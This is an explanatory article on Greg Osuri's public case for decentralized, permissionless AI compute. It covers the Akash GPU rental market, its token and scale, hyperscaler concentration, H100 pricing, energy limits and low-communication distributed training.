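# Greg Osuri's public arguments for decentralized and open AI compute

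## Greg Osuri and how the Akash computing market works

Greg Osuri is a software developer and the founder of Akash, an online market where anyone can rent computers or offer their own for rent. In interviews, talks and articles since 2023, he has argued that a few companies control access to the computers AI needs, and that electricity shortages are a reason to spread those computers out. He also wants AI to run on open software and on machines that people can rent without permission.

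Osuri's subject is compute, the computing power that goes into AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours of use of a GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on (he mentions Nvidia's A100 and H100 most). Compute is needed both for training, which means building a model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Many companies rent compute over the internet instead of buying machines. The largest providers of rented compute, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

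Governments can regulate AI by tracking or limiting access to chips and computing power, an approach called compute governance. One of its tools is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A market that lets anybody rent GPUs without approval is in tension with such rules, so Osuri's arguments bear on AI policy even when he is talking about prices or power lines.

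### Osuri's career and public statements

Osuri started out at IBM and in 2008 designed the first cloud architecture for Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care company, according to his Blockworks speaker biography, *Greg Osuri*. He later founded AngelHack, which organises short programming contests called hackathons. The crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki's entry, *Greg Osuri*, dates AngelHack to November 2011, his company Overclock Labs to June 2015 and the first work on Akash to 2018. The Akash network launched in 2020.

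He also wrote open-source code, which anyone may read, change and reuse. He contributed to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and to Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. He told Software Engineering Daily, a programming podcast, that he fixed a lot of bugs in Terraform because the licence was permissive and he felt a sense of ownership. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, later changed the licence. He also complains that Amazon earns far more from hosting open-source programs than it gives back to the people who write them. He says no single company could change Akash's licence or profit from Akash in this way.

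That interview, from some months after Akash added GPUs in 2023, is available as a full transcript and is the most detailed account he has given of how the market works. Blockworks' *Permissionless preview* is a condensed interview from July 2024 in which he speaks more frankly about what goes wrong. CoinDesk's *Greg Osuri* (2024) is a profile focused on the idea of using blockchains to pool scattered hardware.

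His later statements, mostly about energy, are more often found in summary. The programme of ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, includes an abstract for Osuri's talk, *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, a post on Akash's own blog, summarises a talk Osuri gave at the NEARCON conference in San Francisco. The most convenient source for his testimony to Congress is his own retelling in a two-hour interview, which The Changelog's *Solving the AI energy crisis* (2025) describes in a couple of lines. Summaries tend to leave out the premises behind his conclusions, so the two long interviews deserve more weight as evidence of exactly what he claims.

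### How a tenant rents a machine

On Akash, providers rent out computers to tenants. Osuri likes to compare the arrangement to Airbnb. A provider may be a professional data centre or a small business with a few spare servers, and in early 2026 Akash opened sign-ups for Homenode, a programme that extends the offer to people with GPUs at home. The provider installs Akash's free software, registers the machine and lists its location, its chips and the standards the site meets.

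The tenant writes a short file describing the program to run and the conditions, such as the type of GPU, the location, the minimum uptime and the highest acceptable price. This is posted as an order on Akash's blockchain, a ledger that many separate computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it. Providers that meet the conditions then bid in a reverse auction, where sellers compete by asking for less, and the tenant picks one of the bids.

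At that point the blockchain records a lease and handles payment from the tenant's deposit. If the deposit runs out, the lease ends, which has surprised some users. The program runs on the provider's machine, not on the blockchain, and the tenant connects to that machine directly.

Suppose a tenant wants one H100 for ten hours, will pay up to $2.50 an hour, and will accept only providers that a trusted auditor has checked. Provider A asks $1.60 an hour but has no audit. Providers B and C are both audited and ask $1.90 and $2.30. The tenant never sees A's bid because the order screens it out. B would cost $19 in total and C would cost $23. The tenant can choose either, and C may be worth the extra $4 if it is nearer the tenant's customers or has a better record of staying online. Osuri told Blockworks that Akash has an auction mechanism but no selection mechanism, and that it is the tenant's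 job to judge each provider's privacy and reliability.

Providers don't have to bid on a request. In *Akash Network*, a review for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent one H200 but could get neither that nor its predecessor, the H100. When they asked for cheaper consumer GPUs, they waited hours for bids. They rated the service "underperforming", though they thought it could improve quickly if Akash fixed a few critical problems.

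The auditors are companies that check what providers claim about themselves. If a provider advertises a hundred servers in San Jose and compliance with American health-privacy law, an auditor asks for the paperwork and posts the result on the blockchain. Overclock Labs is one of them. Osuri says this gives tenants guarantees of performance, but that seems too strong. Paperwork can establish which certificates a data centre holds, but it is weak evidence that a given machine is fast or will be running tomorrow. Akash's own engineers acknowledged in a 2026 proposal, republished by Polkachu, that tenants had no trustworthy signal on the blockchain of a provider's quality or even its authenticity.

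### The AKT token

Osuri says the first purpose of AKT, Akash's digital token, is to secure the blockchain. Holders assign their tokens to about 100 validators, the machines that keep the ledger, and receive a share of hosting fees in return. Each token carries one vote, so an attacker would need to buy a great many tokens to falsify the ledger. Holders also vote on changes to the network, and providers put down AKT as collateral when they bid.

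Tenants can also pay in AKT, but businesses dislike paying in a currency that might move 20% in the middle of a job. Akash therefore let them pay in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, but AKT then played a shrinking part in the trade. In March 2026 Akash tried to fix this. It now uses a tenant's payment to buy AKT on the open market, then destroys that AKT to create a stable credit named ACT. The provider receives the credit and can convert it into new AKT at the current price.

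Javed writes that this makes every job on the network deflationary, meaning it shrinks the supply of AKT. That is true only while providers hold their credits. At a price of $0.50 per token, a $100 payment destroys 200 tokens, and 200 new ones are created if the provider converts the credits to AKT at the same price.

### Permissionless, open-source, distributed, decentralized

Osuri often uses these words together, but they mean different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

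Akash is a permissionless market, meaning that anyone can buy or sell computing on it without approval from a central operator. Individual providers may still refuse a tenant, and Akash gives them software to help spot abuse. A permissionless market can still be hard to join. In 2024 Osuri said that less than 1% of website visitors ended up paying for a machine, and he blamed the need to install a crypto wallet and buy tokens first. Javed's *2025 Year in Review* records that Akash has since added credit-card payment and sign-in through Google or GitHub.

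"Open-source" describes Akash's code, which anyone can copy and run privately. Osuri says the US Department of Defense has done so. Outsiders can't rent anything on the department's copy, even though the software is open-source. For AI models, "open-weight" means that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, while "open-source" strictly also requires open code and, by some definitions, information about the training data.

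A distributed system is spread over many places, whoever owns it. Amazon's cloud is distributed because it has data centres all over the world, all of which Amazon controls. Akash is also distributed, but its machines belong to dozens of different owners. This makes it decentralized too, meaning that many independent parties own and run the system and no single one controls it.

Akash's machines are thoroughly decentralized, but the project around them is less so. Osuri told Blockworks that Akash would survive if Overclock disappeared. But Akash Network's *Upgrading to COSMOS v0.47* (2024), a funding proposal, described the work of more than 350 contributors as "coordinated and led by" the Overclock team. A few months later, Akash Network (2025) acknowledged that market making (standing ready to buy and sell AKT so that other people can trade it) depended on Overclock, and asked voters to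 change that. Akash might well survive without the company, since the code is public and other firms work on it, but this is untested.

### How big Akash is

Early in 2026 Akash announced an all-time high of $5 million in compute spending. This figure is the total tenants had spent since the beginning, so it reaches a new high whenever anyone spends more. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, mistakenly wrote that spending hit an all-time high in the first three months of the year. The annual figures support the cumulative reading. Tenants spent $1.38 million in 2024 and $3.15 million in 2025, which leaves less than half a million dollars for the first quarter of 2026 and all the years before 2024 combined.

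Revenue from leases fell 45% that quarter, to $253,250, according to figures from the crypto research firm Messari reported by TokenPost. New leases rose 27%, to 43,540, so tenants were starting more jobs but paying much less for each.

Some of the growth figures for 2025 also look better than they are. Tenants created 3.1 million deployments, more than five times the number in 2024, but new leases grew by only 2%, to 126,025. A deployment starts as a request and needs a lease before it can run on anyone's machine. There were about 25 deployments for every lease, up from four or five the year before. Javed attributes the surge to a shift towards short bursts of AI inference. Short jobs need leases too, so this cannot fully explain it, and a spam attack in March 2025 may account for part of it. Spending is a more reliable measure, and it more than doubled.

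Even so, the sums are tiny by the standards of the cloud industry. Osuri told Software Engineering Daily that a typical tenant was a funded startup spending between $50 and $200 an hour. A single tenant at the top of that range, running continuously for a year, would spend $1.75 million, more than half of what all Akash tenants spent in 2025. The network had a little over 1,000 GPUs that year. In the same interview, Osuri counted 76 active providers and hoped for 1,000 by the end of the following year; Nanos and colleagues later found 64 listed. Akash's own record can therefore support Osuri's arguments only at a small scale, but this doesn't refute them, because they are mostly about what open markets for compute could do.

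### The move to Solana

In October 2025 Osuri announced a plan to retire Akash's own blockchain and move to another. The Block reported that he regarded Solana, a large public blockchain that hosts many projects, as a "strong contender". Akash (2026) confirmed the choice of Solana on 2 November 2026, when a week-long vote of token holders closed with 97.3% in favour on a turnout of 69.4%.

So far the holders have approved only moving the token to Solana. Daodu explains that they will be able to swap each AKT for one on the new chain, through a one-way portal that stays open for two years. Moving the marketplace, which handles orders and leases, requires a second vote, which has no date. Before that switch, Akash wants a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more operators, followed by a 14-day rehearsal.

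One attraction of Solana is its lower cost. Akash pays about 100 validators to keep its ledger, whereas it expects the entire marketplace to incur Solana fees of 0.075 SOL a day, roughly $7 at early November prices. The reverse auction can work much as before on either chain, and very little of Osuri's case about AI depends on which ledger holds the leases. But if the marketplace follows AKT to Solana, the token will no longer secure the blockchain, which Osuri once described as its primary purpose. His boast that no one can shut down Akash will then depend on Solana's validators.

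### Osuri's commercial interest

Osuri has a financial interest in the computing market he promotes. He is chief executive of Overclock Labs, a for-profit company, and he told Software Engineering Daily that the company was one of the biggest holders of AKT, without giving a number. Other documents give only some indication of the scale. By February 2025, Overclock had put 3.5 million AKT into market making over two years, worth about $2.1 million at the early November 2026 price of $0.61. The company also asks the network's community fund for AKT to pay for development, and Akash Network's *Cosmos SDK v0.53 Migration* (2024) describes how it holds those tokens in a separate wallet and sells them. Osuri has said that more use of Akash pushes up the price of AKT, so Overclock stands to gain when he persuades customers to use it.

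## The argument that a few cloud companies control access to AI computing

Osuri's complaint against the big cloud companies has four premises:

1. A few companies dominate the cloud.
2. They ration GPUs and set the price of using them.
3. They can cut a customer off.
4. Whoever has compute has better prospects.

Osuri concludes that access to AI computing shouldn't depend on a few cloud companies, and that anyone should be able to rent a GPU without asking permission. He doesn't lay the argument out this formally, but all its parts are in his interviews and talks.

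In a 2023 podcast summarised in Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, he called the cloud industry "essentially, an oligopoly", meaning a market with only a few sellers. He said everyone pays a "cloud tax" because half of what people spend on online subscriptions goes to cloud providers. According to TOKEN2049's *Democratizing Access to AI Resources* (2024), the organiser's summary of a talk he gave at a crypto conference in Singapore, he warned of "digital feudalism", in which a select few control the resources that everybody else needs. He proposed turning compute into a public utility.

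The 50% in the "cloud tax" looks too high as a general figure. DAIC Capital's *Akash Network (AKT)*, a guide sympathetic to the project, says software companies spend that much of their revenue on the cloud only "on occasion". The "tax" is also only the amount a provider can charge above the price in a competitive market. If $5 of a $10 subscription goes to Amazon, much of that $5 pays for chips, electricity and engineers, which any host would have to pay for. The size of the tax therefore depends largely on how much competition Amazon faces.

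### How concentrated the cloud is

The world's cloud market can fairly be called an oligopoly. Amazon had 26% of it in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The next largest companies, Alibaba and Oracle, had 4% each.

However, the same three companies are only back to roughly the market share they had when Osuri complained, in a market that has since grown from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. They also take customers from each other. Over the past year, Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three. SpaceX now has 3% of the market, and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, has 2%. Synergy's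 chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit. All these figures cover websites and storage as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to who controls GPUs.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked beyond market shares in a 21-month investigation of cloud services. It found that Amazon and Microsoft took as much as 70% of British customers' cloud spending, and that technical and commercial barriers made it hard to switch providers, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing hurt Amazon and Google, so the big three hardly act as a bloc. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) recommended further investigations that could have put Amazon and Microsoft under special rules. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue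 these for now and accepted voluntary commitments instead, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the decision as unsurprising in a market with several major players and no sole monopolist.

The EU may go further and place extra duties on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under its Digital Markets Act. In June the European Commission (2026), in *Commission reaches preliminary position*, took the provisional view that both should count as "gatekeepers". Neither meets the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission pointed to lock-in, high switching costs and the share of new AI demand that both companies keep within their own ecosystems. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*,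 cited a Bloomberg report that a decision was in draft. In early December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, still had only unnamed sources for that report and no confirmation from the Commission.

Osuri's first premise is sound, and regulators partly agree with him that the market works badly. But they worry mainly that existing Amazon and Microsoft cloud customers find it hard to leave, while Osuri's second premise is about people who can't get access.

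### The shortage and the Columbia student

In 2023 Osuri said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had no A100s or H100s to rent on demand. His favourite example is a Columbia student who couldn't find a GPU anywhere until he tried Akash. *The AI boom's chip shortage has an unlikely hero* (Albergotti, 2023) is the source of the story, and most of it is accurate. Ishan Dhanani, a graduate student in computer science, wanted to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 (train the finished model further). He could get nothing from Amazon, the smaller providers were always sold out, and going through the university was difficult. On Akash he rented an A100 for about seven hours at $1.10 an hour, for a total of less than $8.

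Dhanani and two friends then founded Agora Labs to help other people book GPUs. Osuri later told Blockworks that the student had sold his company, but Albergotti, writing within months of its founding, mentions no sale. Osuri has also called Akash the "de-facto platform" for such students, according to Coinage's *How Nvidia is Boosting DePin Projects Like Akash*. One student is weak evidence for that, and although Osuri has also named the University of Texas and the University of Rochester as users, he didn't say how much they use it.

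Albergotti's article has a second case that Osuri could use more often. Logan Cerkovnik, who ran a startup called Thumper AI, couldn't get enough GPUs from Amazon either. He looked at smaller providers, but using them meant talking to salespeople, negotiating a price and being vetted. He chose Akash because it was quick. The best practical argument for permissionless access is that a customer with a small job can start work in the time it would take to arrange a sales call.

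The hyperscalers did not necessarily cause the shortage. Dhanani found that the small providers were sold out too. Osuri himself told Horn, an Akash marketing manager, in an interview in *Democratizing the Cloud* that chipmakers preferred to sell directly to large AI companies and that cloud companies had become a lower priority for them. By that account, Amazon was also waiting for chips. But Amazon did control who got the chips it had, and a big customer on a long contract is an easier choice than a student who wants one GPU for an evening.

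GPUs are still scarce. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, reports that all three hyperscalers were short of capacity in October 2026. Nebius, one of the smaller GPU clouds, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by at least 17% on 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

### The price of an H100

Osuri says that Akash has no control over prices and that a free market sets them. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for his claim that Akash is cheap. In 2023 he said that unpopular machines cost about 80% less on Akash than at Amazon, but that H100s cost more than people would normally expect to pay. By July 2024 he was quoting an H100 price about an eighth of Amazon's. Fierce Electronics' *Akash is an Airbnb for GPUs* had cited a similar price from Akash's website that April, and Akash Network's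 *GPU Rental Pricing* lists the current price.

For comparison, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) covers both what customers of smaller GPU clouds pay and what providers advertise. The Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) also has figures from Ornn, a platform for trading compute.

| Date | Price measured | Source | One H100 for an hour |
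|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Akash, website listing | Fierce Electronics | $1.58 |
| July 2024 | Akash, as quoted by Osuri | Blockworks | $1.49 |
| July 2024 | Amazon, as quoted by Osuri | Blockworks | $12 |
| September 2026 | Cloud rental rate from Ornn | 정 | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | Smaller clouds, actual transactions | EconoTimes | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | 34 providers, median advertised rate | EconoTimes | $3.53 |
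| November 2026 | Akash, average of recent bids | Akash Network | $2.73 |

Akash's price has risen 83% since Osuri quoted it. It is now a cent below what customers of smaller clouds pay and 23% below the median advertised rate. The second comparison is fairer because Akash's figure is also an asking price. But prices change quickly. Ornn's rose 22% in the month before the September reading, so even a 23% gap between October and November prices may not mean much.

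The $12 Amazon price doesn't show how much a tenant saves today. For the old ratio to hold, Amazon would now have to charge about $22 an hour for a chip released in 2022. Ornn's September figure for the B200, a much newer and more powerful chip, was $6.75.

Prices ought to rise in a shortage, so none of this is a criticism of Akash as a market. But an open market still rations GPUs by price. The increase hardly matters for small jobs like Dhanani's seven hours on an A100, which would cost about $12 at Akash's current rate. For a startup renting a hundred A100s around the clock, the same increase would add about $500,000 a year.

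### Why 59 of 64 H100s were idle

In the 2024 interview, Blockworks asked Osuri why Akash's website showed 59 of its 64 H100s as available if they were 90% cheaper than Amazon's.

"People find it hard to use," Osuri answered. He said many users came through one company, Brev.dev, whose demand went up and down, and that customers mostly used H100s for training and released them when a job finished. He said 50% to 60% of the H100s were normally in use.

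The figure was 8% on the day of the question. That was a single reading, but it wasn't an anomaly, since Fierce Electronics had found at least 49 H100s available in April. In 2023, Osuri had claimed "near 100% utilization" for the most powerful GPUs.

His explanation is plausible, since customers then needed a crypto wallet and tokens, but it weakens his argument. If H100s at an eighth of Amazon's price sat idle because people couldn't complete the checkout, then Akash had its own barrier to entry, which kept out the students and small startups Osuri wanted to let in. Some customers may also have decided that the low price wasn't worth the risk of using a stranger's machine. Card payments have since removed much of the checkout problem, but they don't reduce that risk.

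Idle machines also make it hard for supply to grow. Osuri conceded that buying H100s only to rent them out on Akash wouldn't be economical "without incentives", meaning subsidies. Dhanani's A100, which Albergotti says cost $15,000, illustrates the problem. Even ignoring electricity costs, the owner would need almost 19 months of constant rental at $1.10 an hour to earn that back, or more than three years if the chip were rented half the time.

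Such a price makes sense only for someone who already owns the chip, as many people did in 2023. Abrams (2023), in *Why Akash Network Is Building An Airbnb For The Cloud*, notes that the Ethereum blockchain once ran on about $19 billion worth of GPUs, which were no longer needed after it changed how it secures its ledger. Foundry, a bitcoin-mining company, listed GPUs on Akash. But owners have spare capacity only after meeting their own needs and those of better-paying customers, so there is less of it in a shortage. This may be why Nanos and colleagues could not rent an H100 on Akash.

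### Hetzner and the power to cut customers off

Osuri told Blockworks that hyperscalers sometimes crush small companies by taking away their access once they become successful, but he didn't name one. His better example is Hetzner, a German hosting company that changed its terms of service in 2022 to keep blockchain systems off its machines. DAIC Capital repeats his figures that Hetzner hosted 15% of Ethereum's nodes, the computers that run the network, and as many as 42% of Solana's. These figures count machines and don't measure how much of either network's voting power was at Hetzner, which depends on the tokens behind each machine.

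The case shows that a host can choose to turn away a whole class of customers. It is weaker evidence of an oligopoly, because Hetzner isn't one of the big three and a host of any size could do the same. The customers evidently found other hosts, since Solana recovered well enough for Akash to choose it as the new home of its token. DAIC Capital writes that about 65% of Ethereum's nodes were on Amazon, Google, Hetzner or OVH (a French host) in July 2024. So even after seeing what a host could do, node operators mostly stayed with large companies, and some were apparently still at Hetzner.

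A provider on Akash can also drop a tenant, but the tenant can then post a new order and accept another bid without negotiating a new contract. According to DAIC Capital, stored data is not transferred between providers and is lost when the lease ends. A tenant who loses a machine without warning therefore loses any data on it that isn't backed up elsewhere. Akash does not charge for copying data out, whereas these fees can be significant for customers leaving other clouds.

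### Compute, prosperity and feudalism

"Whoever has compute has a higher chance of prosperity," Osuri told Blockworks. Abrams's article makes a stronger claim just below its headline: "Whoever controls the GPUs, controls the AI." An open market does much more to improve individuals' prospects than to spread control of AI. Dhanani got his start with $8 of computing, and such cheap access can make a difference to one person's prospects. But Akash's thousand or so GPUs do nothing to reduce the power of a company with vast data centres.

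Osuri's comparison to feudalism has a similar problem. If his objection is that a few lords own all the land, Akash changes little for most of its customers, who still rent (Akash even calls them tenants). His case is stronger if the objection is that serfs can't leave, since a market with dozens of providers is a sensible answer to that. This reading is also close to what the British and European authorities found about the difficulty of switching. But Akash is only one possible remedy, and rules that make it easier to leave Amazon or more companies like CoreWeave would also help without requiring a blockchain.

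### Nvidia and the largest clusters

An open market can spread GPU ownership among many people and still leave them all buying from one manufacturer. Nearly all of the GPUs on Akash come from Nvidia, and every GPU on its November price list is an Nvidia model. Nanos and colleagues found an option to request chips from AMD, a rival, but no provider offered them one.

Osuri told Blockworks that Nvidia has "no competition", and when Horn asked whether any other company had comparable training software, he said there was no evidence of it yet. He proposes making better use of existing chips, including older ones, gaming cards and Macs. He suggests techniques such as Low-Rank Adaptation, which adjusts a model by training a small number of added parameters and so needs less powerful hardware. This is reasonable for small, specialised models, and he accepts that the most powerful ones won't run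 on gaming cards. Finding uses for older chips might also help Nvidia, since buyers will pay more for a new chip if they expect to rent it out when it is old.

The newest chips are also a problem for the permissionless ideal. Akash's price list includes the B200 and B300 without prices, and customers have to request access to next-generation chips. Akash sells large clusters in much the same way. Training a big model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange results over very fast connections, which scattered spare machines don't have. Akash therefore offers reserved clusters with the right networking, for a fixed term and at a price quoted to each customer. This is a normal way to sell compute, but it closely resembles the sales negotiations that Cerkovnik wanted to avoid and the long contracts that Osuri complains about.

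### Who controls Akash

Osuri told Blockworks that "no one can pull the plug on Akash." This is plausible for the ledger, which many separate validators maintain, but less clear for the service most newcomers will use. Customers who pay by card use Akash Console, which Akash describes as a managed service. Whoever manages it can close a customer's account, and so can the card company.

His claim that a free market sets the price needs a similar qualification. Providers choose their own bids, and Osuri says Overclock offers guidance on pricing but will never dictate it. But in 2024 he was also testing incentives that he expected to bring in much cheaper providers. Such a subsidy would lower prices for tenants, but someone has to decide who receives it.

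A customer who loses access to Console can still rent computing power directly with a wallet and tokens, though Osuri said that doing so discouraged newcomers.

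## The argument that energy limits favour distributed computing

Energy became Osuri's main argument in 2025. According to The Block's *Akash founder Greg Osuri on DePIN's appeal to mainstream users* (2024), his message for Washington in autumn 2024 was still that regulators should treat networks of physical hardware such as Akash differently from the rest of the crypto industry, and he reported a "productive meeting" with a senior House committee staffer.

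Seven months later, Osuri was a witness at a House hearing on using federal land to power new technology. The staff memo by Lane and Bambrick (2025), *Unleashing a Golden Age*, lists him for 21 May 2025, before the oversight subcommittee of the House Natural Resources Committee. Streater (2025) explained beforehand, in *House panel will discuss barriers to energy production*, that the Republican majority wanted more drilling, coal mining and transmission lines on that land. The other witnesses included the head of the American Coal Council.

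In his July 2025 CoinDesk article, *Decentralized Infrastructure Allows America to Compete on AI*, Osuri called massive centralized data centres "obsolete" and recommended smaller clusters near solar, wind and geothermal power. In the abstract of his ICML talk the same month, he criticized hyperscalers for burning fossil fuels. In September he told Cointelegraph, a crypto news site, that training AI models could soon require the output of a nuclear reactor, and he compared home GPUs to early bitcoin mining.

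The argument combines three claims:

- Large data centres will run short of electricity.
- Small sites can use electricity and chips that now sit idle.
- Many such sites can train AI models together.

All three points are about where computers are, not who owns them. A hyperscaler could accept all of them and respond by building more sites of its own. So even if the energy argument is entirely right, it supports distributed computing but not a decentralized market like Akash.

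### Will large data centres run short of power?

In the CoinDesk article, Osuri wrote that American data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and that AI would use between 165 and 326 TWh a year by 2028. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Both figures match a May 2025 MIT Technology Review analysis that drew on research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But the 2024 figure covers all data centres, including those that host websites and store files, while the 2028 figure covers only AI.

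The mistake weakens his case, because a quick reader could conclude from his numbers that consumption might grow by about 60% or even fall. The MIT Technology Review analysis estimated that AI itself used 53 to 76 TWh in 2024, so the forecast was that its use would triple or quadruple within four years. He also wrote that the forecast consumption would be enough to power 22% of American households, which is about right for the top of the range but nearly double the correct figure for the bottom.

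His ICML abstract gives a forecast of 600 TWh a year by 2040 for all AI training and inference, which he credited to unnamed industry reports. This is hard to reconcile with the CoinDesk article's figure, that AI in the United States alone could use 326 TWh by 2028. Together, the two figures would imply fairly slow growth over the following twelve years.

Better evidence came up at the hearing. Lane and Bambrick quoted the Berkeley laboratory's finding that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and its forecast of 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Another witness, Paige Lambermont of a free-market think tank, cited forecasts that data centres would need 47 gigawatts of new power by 2030 (Goldman Sachs) or 59 gigawatts by 2029 (S&P Global). *Testimony of Paige Lambermont* added that more than 79 gigawatts of gas, coal and nuclear plants were due to retire by 2034. By then, 18 of the 20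 regions that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation monitors would have too little spare capacity for extreme heat or cold.

Forecasts like these have been wrong before. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) called AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain" and warned that companies could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power plants nobody needs. He estimated that technical efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, agrees that demand is uncertain but still expects it to grow significantly.

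So far efficiency has not reduced demand, and cheaper AI seems to have led people to use more of it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value and American utilities began to doubt their forecasts. Less than six months later, according to Brookings, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had recommitted to major investments in data centres.

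It is therefore reasonable to expect shortages, mostly local ones. A country can have plenty of electricity while a particular site waits years for a grid connection. Osuri's abstract mentions "transmission constraints" and geographically concentrated demand, which support his case better than the national totals do.

But large companies can also move to where power is available. Lambermont listed several deals to put data centres next to power plants or to buy a plant's output, including Microsoft's agreement to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and Meta's search for one to four gigawatts of nuclear power. She advised Congress to treat AI's demand for electricity as a challenge rather than a crisis, the word Osuri uses. Where electricity is scarce, a company with billions to spend can build its own supply more easily than the owner of a few servers can.

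### The comparison with China

Osuri's CoinDesk article presents energy as a matter of national rivalry. He argues that China's AI effort is well funded and coordinated, that DeepSeek's R1 model rivals the best American ones, and that the United States will lose "the platform war" if it neglects infrastructure. He is inconsistent about which country is ahead, writing in a single paragraph that the United States is "leading, for now" and that "we are far behind them".

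DeepSeek is also a strange example, because it succeeded by getting more out of limited hardware, as he acknowledges when he praises its efficiency. Its success shows that a country can compete in AI despite a shortage of chips, which if anything suggests that infrastructure is less decisive.

The United States is well ahead on chips. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Nvidia controls roughly 85% of the world GPU market, and its CUDA software makes it expensive for developers to switch to a competitor. Osuri would have made a stronger case by comparing generating capacity. China added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which on average produces well below its rated capacity, but the gap is still very large.

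Even so, China's advantage doesn't imply that America should decentralize computing. That advantage comes from building a great deal of generation and transmission, in an effort Osuri himself calls coordinated. The obvious lesson is to build more power plants and power lines, which is roughly what the House majority wanted.

### Idle power and idle chips

The simplest objection to Osuri is that spreading computers out moves their demand for electricity but doesn't reduce it. A hundred one-megawatt sites use as much power as one 100-megawatt site, assuming the same chips do the same work.

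Moving work from a modern data centre to gaming cards would probably raise total energy consumption. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100, a data-centre chip, does two to four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an RTX 4090, a popular gaming card. However, a home avoids some of the energy used for industrial cooling, and the heat is useful in winter.

Osuri's best reply is that where and when electricity is used matter as well as how much is used. A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year and has spare capacity most of the time. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. That is more than either forecast Lambermont cited. However, the customers would need to be flexible but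 would not need to be small, so a hyperscaler that can pause a training run on a hot afternoon would qualify just as well as a hundred small sites.

Small sites can also use power that has no way to reach customers, such as the output of a solar farm that is waiting for a transmission line. But electricity is cheap compared with GPUs. If an H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses 13 cents of electricity an hour. That is about 5% of the $2.73 an hour that it cost to rent an H100 on Akash in November 2026. An owner who moves the GPU to a solar farm with free power but no battery saves 13 cents for every hour it runs and loses $2.73 for every hour it could have been rented but has no power. With sunlight for perhaps a quarter of the time, the owner would lose far more than they saved.

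The calculation looks better for old chips that earn little, for sites with batteries or steady geothermal power, and for anyone who would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. These opportunities are real but narrower than the article suggests.

Osuri also argues that distributed computing is more resilient. He warns that a centralized data centre is a single point of failure, and that losing one power grid could put part of the country into a "technological dark age". Spreading computers over several grids protects against this, but hyperscalers already do so. Independent ownership also protects against failures that affect all of one company's sites at once, such as a faulty software update or a business decision.

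### How distant sites can train one model

In ordinary training across many GPUs, each group holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange and average the adjustments they calculated, so the copies stay identical. This exchange takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but over the internet it can take far longer than the step itself.

Low-communication training makes the exchange rare. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works like this:

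1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting point and sends that difference.
4. The sites average the differences, use the result to update the shared model, and start again.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites training it exchange parameters after every step, the GPUs spend less than 1% of their time computing. If the sites exchange parameters every 500 steps, the GPUs compute for 5,000 seconds and wait for 1,120, so they are busy 82% of the time.

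| Connection | Data per exchange | Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 140 GB | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 140 GB | 500 | 82% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 35 GB (compressed) | 500 | 95% |
| 100 megabits per second | 140 GB | 500 | 31% |
| 100 megabits per second | 35 GB (compressed) | 500 | 64% |

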